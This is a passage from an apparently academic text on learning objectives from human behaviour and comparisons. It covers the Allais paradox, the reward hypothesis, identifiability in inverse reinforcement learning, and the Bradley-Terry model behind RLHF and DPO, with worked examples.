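| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

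Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, but no utility function allows both preferences. If u($0) = 0, preferring L2 to L1 means that u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.66 u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 means the reverse inequality. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair have the same prize, and under independence a shared prize should not affect which lottery a person prefers.

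People who make these choices can give a sensible reason for them. L2 guarantees a prize, and an extra $100 doesn't seem worth one chance in 100 of leaving with nothing. With L3 and L4, the person will probably leave with nothing anyway.

Leonard Savage at first made the same choices, but after laying out the lotteries by ticket number, he decided he had been mistaken and changed his answer to the second pair. Another defence of independence is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" is worse than plain "nothing". The choices then break no axiom. But the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that with enough redescription any choices would satisfy the axioms, so the theory would rule nothing out.

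The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the axiom instead. In her theory, people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose utility equals dollars, and a person raises the probability of getting at least a given amount to the power 1.25 before using it as a weight. L1 is then worth 2,395 and L2 2,400, while L3 is worth 625 and L4 623, which reproduces the Allais choices. Applying the theory requires learning a second function, for attitudes to risk, along with the utilities.

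### The reward hypothesis

A driver or a robot makes a long series of choices, and we may care about the series as a whole. Reinforcement learning handles this by giving the agent a reward at every step. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards, where each reward is a single number.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and they asked whether some reward could make every acceptable policy better than every other policy. Their main example has two states and two actions, like a museum's guide robot that alternates between two rooms and speaks either English or French in each. Suppose the museum wants each language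 in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. Let a and b be the total discounted reward, over the robot's whole run, for speaking English and French respectively in the first room, and let c and d be the same for the second room.

| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | Yes | a + d |
| French | English | Yes | b + c |
| English | English | No | a + c |
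| French | French | No | b + d |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable policies. So no rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid also has no Markov reward if the state records only the robot's position.

Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without a suitable reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient algorithm can find a reward for a given task and environment or report that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works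 in all of them, so the designer has to know where the agent will operate.

For any single policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an example, a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is usually what the agent was supposed to work out.

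### The extra condition on time

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the utility that the step adds. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, which the agent may not be able to remember in full.

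For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history A with t placed in front. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Starting with the same step may weaken a preference between two continuations, by the same factor for every pair, but it may not reverse the preference. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities. If γ(t) = 1, a coin flip between t·A and B must be exactly as good as a coin flip between t·B and A.)

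The reward follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is a discounted sum of rewards, written one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so such a reward exists exactly when all five axioms hold. The discount comes from the preferences too, and may differ from step to step.

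The museum's preferences break the fifth axiom. French in the second room is better after English in the first, and worse after French. Multiplying a fixed preference about the second room by nonnegative numbers can't produce both results, because it never reverses the preference. Someone who dislikes eating the same dinner two nights in a row has preferences of the same kind. Adding the last language spoken to the state solves the problem, because a reward of 1 for each change of language is then enough.

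So the reward hypothesis is true of only some goals. Bowling and colleagues' result also depends on how they interpret the hypothesis. They count one policy as better than another if, beyond some length of time, it always leads to a better distribution of histories. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (2024)* points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to exclude goals that can't be compared or traded off, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

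### When an axiom fails

The bound on the harm from a stand-in objective uses e, the largest gap between the stand-in and the intended loss. If the person's preferences break one of the axioms, no intended loss of the assumed form exists, so e is undefined and the bound does not apply. A learner will still return a function, but if it is trained on the Allais choices, any utilities it finds will contradict at least one of the two choices, however much data there is. A theorem may guarantee that the learner gets close to the best-fitting function, but that function does not represent the person's preferences.

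Objectives that engineers write down can fail in the same way. Suppose a delivery company wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping expected damage to at most 1. Plan X makes 10 deliveries with a damage of 2, and plan Y makes 5 with none, so the company prefers Y because X exceeds the damage limit. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or stays in the depot. Choosing X then gives 5 deliveries on average with an expected damage of 1, which is within the limit, while choosing Y gives 2.5, so the company prefers X. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example.

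*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* raises, but does not settle, the question of whether such a failure is a fault in the objective or in the axiom. The answer can also depend on how widely the axiom is applied. Some learning methods add a bonus for choosing actions at random, although someone who maximises expected utility never gains by randomising. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality (2026)* applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness, which makes the bonus compatible with the axioms.

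Another response is to give the learner a different kind of objective. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward (2023)* proves that several rewards together can distinguish any set of deterministic policies from the rest. The museum could use one reward for English and one for French, and require both totals to be above zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems (2026)* replaces the reward with a number measuring how strongly one state-action pair is preferred to another. Objectives like these need their own guarantees, because a theorem about regret on a single reward does not cover them.

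### Describing choices and acting for someone

Economists use expected utility both to predict what people will choose and to recommend what they should choose, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Evidence against one use need not count against the other. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and found the Allais pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and it reverses under some other conditions. These findings matter for predicting choices, but they don't establish whether the pattern is a mistake, which is what an adviser would need to know.

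Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by arguing that a person may have goals that satisfy the axioms and still make choices that serve those goals badly. The theorem can then still apply to people's goals, but the goals are harder to learn, because a learner mostly sees choices. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Nathan Lambert describes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as the justification for fitting reward models to people's comparisons of AI responses. He also doubts that its assumptions hold in this setting, because preferences change over time and depend on how the options appear on the screen.

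Suppose an AI assistant has to choose lotteries for someone who prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. The assistant can predict the person's next choice by copying this pattern, but to act in the person's interest, it has to decide whether the pattern reflects a considered attitude to risk, as Buchak would allow, or a mistake, as Savage concluded about his own preferences. If it is a mistake, the assistant also has to decide which of the two choices to overrule, and it can't determine that from the choices alone.

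## Inferring the objective from behaviour

The Allais choices could reflect an attitude to risk or a mistake, and this kind of ambiguity is a general difficulty in learning what people want by watching what they do. The best-known method for doing so is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy, or a record of somebody acting, and looks for the reward behind it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for a good policy.

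Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward. A learner that only copies behaviour also copies the demonstrator's mistakes, and has no guidance in situations the demonstrator never met. A reward is often a shorter description of the task, and an agent can use it to plan in new situations.

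### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

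Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner p maps each reward R to a policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows π perfectly in every state, so further observation would not help it. Its remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward.

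Their first result is that any reward fits any policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π is compatible with every R. Three pairs are especially simple. Suppose a man oversleeps every Monday and misses his train:

| Planner | Reward | What the man wants |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for any reward | 0 for everything | Nothing at all |
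| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | To miss the train |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | To do anything except what he does |

All three pairs predict everything the man will ever do, so no observation can rule any of them out. But each implies a very different way for an assistant to help him.

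Armstrong and Mindermann use Tom Everitt and colleagues' bound on the possible harm. Whatever policy an agent follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. For any reward R, the agent's regret is the highest possible total reward minus its own total. Under −R, its regret is its total under R minus the lowest possible total under R. The two regrets add up to the range between the highest and lowest totals, so one of them is at least half that range. Choosing the R with the widest range gives the bound. For example, if one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, an agent that can't tell which is which can flip a coin, and its expected regret is then 1, half the maximum of 2.

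### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Results like this usually go away once the learner prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here they don't. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it, and reason as follows:

1. Any compatible pair produces π by one short operation, which is to apply p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π.
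2. Short programs also turn π into each of the three pairs in the table. So these pairs are hardly more complex than π.
3. Each of the three is therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair.

They also argue that the pair we would consider correct is more complex. It has to separate preference from error in every situation, and π does not contain that information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how much of each person's offer was due to this bias. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people differed over which Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This part of the case is only a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined the correct pair.

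But even if the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's true reward from its exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), and reversing the two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result is false in some languages, such as one that uses the single character "0" for the correct pair and very long strings for all the others. Their result is about languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. The objection seems weak in practice, because somebody would already need to know the correct pair to design a language that favours it.

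Other objections concern how simplicity is measured. A measure that included running time might exclude the greedy planner, which is slow because it has to run π once for every possible action. But it would not exclude the indifferent planner, which is as fast as π, or the other two pairs if a planner may read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward alone doesn't help either, because each of the three pairs has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

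Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards would probably settle the matter for us in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we would be relying on the many assumptions we already make whenever we interpret other people's behaviour. We might assume, for example, that Alice plans in roughly the same way whether or not she knows Bob's cards. If Alice were a program whose variables meant what their names suggest, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. A brain has no variable names, so we can't inspect it this way.

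People nevertheless judge each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that a learner needs such assumptions too, because it can't get them from observation. A machine in an assistance game also needs them, since it has to work out a person's reward while helping them. The argument doesn't show that the assumptions must be strong, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few minimal ones would be enough.

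### What remains ambiguous when the planner is known

Most methods assume a particular planner. The simplest assumption is that the person acts optimally. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the person makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a and then acting optimally, and β is larger for a more reliable person.

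Even with the right planner, several rewards may fit the behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f from rewards to data. Two rewards belong to the same class if f produces the same data from both, and no amount of that data can distinguish them. The paper also treats a use of the reward as a function g, which might, for example, return the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if g gives the same result for all rewards in the same class, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

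The most important source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount rate. Over a whole run, each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state is left. All runs from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

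Suppose a woman can be at home or in the park, and at each step she either stays or moves. She has a discount rate of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the park. The last two columns apply shaping with Φ(home) = 0 and two values of Φ(park):

| Step | Original reward | Φ(park) = 10 | Φ(park) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to park | 1 | 10 | 91 |
| Stay in the park | 1 | 0 | −9 |
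| Park to home | 0 | −10 | −100 |

The original reward describes someone who enjoys being in the park. The second describes someone who enjoys arriving and hates leaving, and the third someone who dislikes every minute there but would hate leaving even more. Yet under all three, the total reward is 10 for going to the park and staying there, and 0 for staying at home. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the probability that she leaves home for the park at each step is 73% under any of the three rewards.

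Economists face the same problem when they estimate dynamic discrete choice models. They often add a rule that picks one reward from each class. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls this rule a normalisation. If the rule is that staying put has zero reward, the learner would return the middle column even if the original reward were the true one.

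Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown about the objective even with unlimited data from several sources. For comparisons, they assume a person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, either without error or with an error probability that is a logistic function of the difference in total reward.

| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
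| Boltzmann-rational behaviour in every state | Potential shaping, and changes among an action's possible outcomes that leave its average reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps that can't be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

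Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, because how often a person errs depends on how close the two options are in value. Inferring the objective from these errors works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

Almost all of this ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. Boltzmann-rational behaviour even determines the ranking of all policies. The exception is error-free comparisons, which give only an order. That is not enough for choosing between gambles, as with the holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

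### Using the reward somewhere else

Inverse reinforcement learning is most attractive when the agent will work in a new environment, but its guarantees are weakest there. Suppose an assistant has learned the reward in the last column of the park table and plans with a discount rate of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Under this reward, going to the park and staying there totals 91 − 9 × 0.95/0.05 = −80, so the assistant recommends staying at home. Under the woman's real reward, going to the park is worth 20 at the new rate.

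A change in how actions work can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward with the properties they describe gives 1 for any rightward move and −1 for any leftward move. Another gives −1 for straight right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, and the opposite values for leftward moves. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both, so behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

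They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the discount rate or the effects of actions change at all, however slightly, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour include some that are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. (For the discount rate, this requires that actions make some difference to what happens next.)

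These are worst-case results, and they weaken under some assumptions. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads, the two rewards for the slippery grid are ruled out. If the reward depends only on the state, behaviour determines it up to a constant in suitable environments, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). But these restrictions help only if the person's real reward satisfies them.

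Watching the same person in several environments is a better remedy because it adds information rather than assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee that the learned reward transfers, even when they don't identify the reward completely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a guarantee of this kind to demonstrators who are slightly wrong about the task. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour. The result doesn't cover people who never act at random, because the randomness makes the reward identifiable.

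### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate also study learners that make wrong assumptions about how the person plans. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the person departs from it at all. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong β and still rank policies correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the reward. It will also find the best policy as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

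A wrong discount rate is much more serious. Suppose a student goes to a party worth 1 instead of studying for an exam that is worth 2 but is five days away. With a discount rate of 0.8 a day, the exam is worth only 0.66 to the student now. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.95 can explain the choice only if the exam is worth less than 1.29, so it mistakes impatience for not caring about the exam. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the learned reward about 0.5 or more from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated. The same holds for errors about the effects of actions. Most methods assume a constant discount rate, although much evidence indicates that people discount in a more nearly hyperbolic way, with a rate that changes with the delay.

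A good fit does not show that the learner has assumed the right planner. For any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, there is a reward that makes it exactly Boltzmann-rational, so in a single environment the learner can predict the person perfectly with the wrong planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward it finds in such a case is well defined but need not be the person's own. In models of how people choose routes, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that the learned reward may reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed will seem to dislike the bridge. In the bound a + 2e, more demonstrations reduce a, but a wrong planner adds to e.

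It is less clear how often errors this large occur in practice. Skalse and Abate's proofs need only one reward for which the error is large, and it may be a reward that nobody has. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners led to large errors but better planners reduced them. Another option is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties.

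### Learning from uncertain decisions

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a simpler problem, inverse decision theory, in which a person makes separate yes-or-no decisions. The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Up to scale and shift, the doctor's loss has only one unknown number, c, between 0 and 1. Needless treatment has a loss of c, and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The doctor should therefore treat when q, the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor observes, is at least c. The learner infers c from the value of q at which the doctor starts to treat.

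Suppose that q has a probability of at least kε of falling within ε below c, and the same for within ε above it. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds c to within ε from

m = ln(2/δ) / (kε)

decisions, rounded up. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if no case falls in one of the two intervals. The chance of that is at most exp(−mkε) for each interval, and setting the sum equal to δ gives the formula. If all values of q are equally likely, k is 1, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the learner needs 74 decisions. If close cases are ten times rarer, it needs 738.

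If every case is clear, q is always 0 or 1, and every value of c leads to the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then recover c from any number of decisions. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so we can learn how a government weighs freedom against public health only from its decisions in uncertain cases, such as a traveller with symptoms and no test.

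Uncertain decisions also help when the doctor is not optimal. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but uses them as well as possible. If the learner knows the doctor uses these two measurements, it can replace q with the probability given them and apply the same formula. If it doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, it can still recover c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If it knows only that the doctor's expected loss is close to the lowest possible, it can't recover c even with unlimited data.

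These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell make normative assumptions. They assume that a correct decision is always better than a mistake, which rules out the reversed pair, and that the doctor chooses the best rule from some set. Under these assumptions, a hospital could, for example, estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance to check whether a doctor weighs mistakes differently for the two groups.

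The learner also needs q. Suppose a doctor considers a missed heart attack 4 times as bad as needless treatment, so that c is 0.2, but believes every risk is twice as high as it is. The doctor will start treating at a true risk of 0.1. A learner that uses the true risks will infer that c is 0.1, and that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 9 times as bad as needless treatment.

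## Inferring the objective from comparisons

People who can't write down a loss or demonstrate a task can often say which of two attempts is better, and developers of language models rely heavily on such comparisons. Learning from these comparisons requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they value, just as inverse reinforcement learning requires a planner. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model.

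### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea to rank chess players in 1929. Each option y has a score r(y), and a person prefers y to y′ with probability

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

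The odds of preferring y to y′ are the exponential of the gap between their scores, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. These odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so under the model the odds of preferring A to C must be 3.5, which means people prefer A 78% of the time.

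Given n comparisons with winners wᵢ and losers lᵢ, the log-likelihood of the scores is

Σ ln σ(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ)).

Maximising the likelihood means minimising the log loss, a proper loss, on the model's prediction of each choice. The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so no data can identify a constant added to all of them.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a language model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

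1. Developers train a model on examples of good responses. This becomes the reference model, and π_ref(y) is its probability of giving response y to a prompt.
2. The reference model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the choices by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(y).
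4. Reinforcement learning adjusts a new model π to maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's responses. It is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the model close to responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from always giving the same high-scoring answer.

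### Deriving direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning on a large language model is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to avoid both it and the separate reward model. Their derivation runs as follows for a single prompt, with sums over all possible responses:

1. Written out in full, the objective is Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].
2. Define a model π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
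3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
4. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of 0 at π = π*. So π* is the best model.
5. By step 3, r(w) − r(l) = β ln(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π*(l)/π_ref(l)). Z has cancelled, which is fortunate because nobody can add up a term for every possible response.
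6. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model in training in place of π*, gives

−ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Lu and colleagues tried to improve on in their search. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue.

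The unknown constant in the scores does not matter here, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves π* unchanged. But the comparisons do not determine β. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, equally often, and people prefer the first in two-thirds of comparisons. The score gap is ln 2, so the best model gives the first response exp((ln 2)/β) times as often as the second. This ratio is 2 if β = 1 and 1,024 if β = 0.1.

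### Which assumptions produce the DPO loss

The derivation relies on the KL penalty, the logistic curve for people's choices, and the log loss for fitting them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, connect these choices to two older theories. The logistic curve comes from the theory of human choice. The other two come from Savage's theory of proper losses, because the KL divergence is the extra expected log loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. DPO therefore uses the log loss twice, and many of its variants replace one of the two uses:

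| Method | Loss behind the penalty | Loss on the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log loss | Log loss |
| IPO | Log loss | Squared error |
| RRHF | Log loss | Matushita loss, which can approach zero for correctly ordered pairs and a straight line for the rest |
| ORPO | Log loss on each response's probability and on the probability of not giving each other response | Log loss |
| AlphaPO | A modified log loss, which may not be proper | Log loss |
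| SimPO | Log loss, with each log-probability divided by the response's length | Log loss, with a fixed margin by which the winner should lead |

Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly increasing loss curve and any choice curve from a broad family, some strictly proper loss links the two. The family includes curves that describe people who sometimes decline to choose. They conclude that designers of new methods no longer need to worry about the choice model.

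That conclusion seems too strong if the aim is to recover people's scores. With unlimited data on a single pair, the DPO loss sets the score gap to the log odds of the choice, whatever curve people follow. Suppose they follow the bell curve, as in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, and A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. People then prefer A to B, and B to C, 84% of the time. The log odds are 1.67 for each of these pairs but 3.76 for A against C. Bradley-Terry scores would require 3.34, the sum of the first two, so no set of them fits all three pairs. The error here is small, but the theorem also allows so many losses that it is no guide to choosing one. In what they call a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared three non-convex losses with the exponential loss. Two did slightly better, with win rates of 54.5% and 53%, and one did worse.

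A different objection concerns the RLHF objective itself. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that most theorems about RLHF guarantee convergence to the maximiser of its own objective, which is no reason to think the objective is right. A penalty for departing from the starting model should normally fade as data accumulate. But with β at 0, the best model gives only top-scoring responses, and with β above 0 the penalty keeps holding the model back. The paper instead assumes that an ideal model π* exists and that people prefer a to b with probability

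π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ).

Maximum likelihood then recovers π*, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This gives the learner a clear target, but γ raises the same problem as β. If people prefer *a* to *b* two times in three, the ideal model produces *a* twice as often as *b* when γ = 1 and four times as often when γ = 0.5, and the comparisons can't show which value of γ is right.

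### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Bradley-Terry scores always put the options in a single order, so they can't represent a cycle like the one among Temkin's cars. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), researchers have documented such cycles in human judgements, animal dominance and competitive games.

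Even when preferences contain no cycles, the model is restrictive. Ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, but the model has only nine free scores to fit them. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes this limitation for any number of options. The model can fit the probabilities exactly only if their log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves in its setting.

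Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the learner finds when no exact fit exists. Let ω be the true probability of preferring y to y′, and let σ(Δ) be the fitted one, where Δ is the difference of their scores. Apart from constants, the Bradley-Terry loss equals the average over pairs of

KL(ω ‖ σ(Δ)),

the divergence between the true and fitted chances for that pair. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the model is true, the best fit has a divergence of zero on every pair in the data, and the weights don't matter. If it is false, the learner has to trade one pair off against another, and the weights determine the result.

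Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. With equal numbers of comparisons, the three options win equally often, and all three scores are equal. Now suppose the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B. At the best fit, the expected number of wins for each option matches the actual number. If C has a score of 0, then by symmetry A has a score of s and B has −s, where

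2σ(2s) + σ(s) = 2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3.

The solution is s ≈ 0.13, so A comes first, C second and B last.

| Pair | First option really wins | Fitted, equal numbers | Fitted, A–B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| B against C | 67% | 50% | 47% |
| C against A | 67% | 50% | 47% |

The fitted order A, C, B is wrong about two of the three pairs, since people usually prefer B to C and C to A. The order A, B, C would have been wrong about only one. Doubling the B–C comparisons instead would have put B first, even though people's preferences were the same. Whoever chooses which pairs to show therefore helps determine the learned objective.

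More comparisons of the same kind do not remove the error that comes from assuming a false model. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on two kinds of artificial comparisons, those that followed the Bradley-Terry model and those that did not. The same scores fit best for both kinds. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting ones both times, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was true and 6.6 when it was false.

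They also give a condition on the data under which a Bradley-Terry fit is always possible. Suppose that, for each prompt, one process produces the winners and another independently produces the losers, with probabilities p₊(y) and p₋(y). The exact score is then

r(y) = ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)),

so a response that is three times as common among winners as among losers has a score of ln 3. Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from independent processes of this kind. Developers can meet the condition by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. They break it if they make each winner by editing the loser, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning sign. It is only a warning, because data can break the condition and still fit the model. This happens, for example, when people with Bradley-Terry preferences choose between randomly drawn responses.

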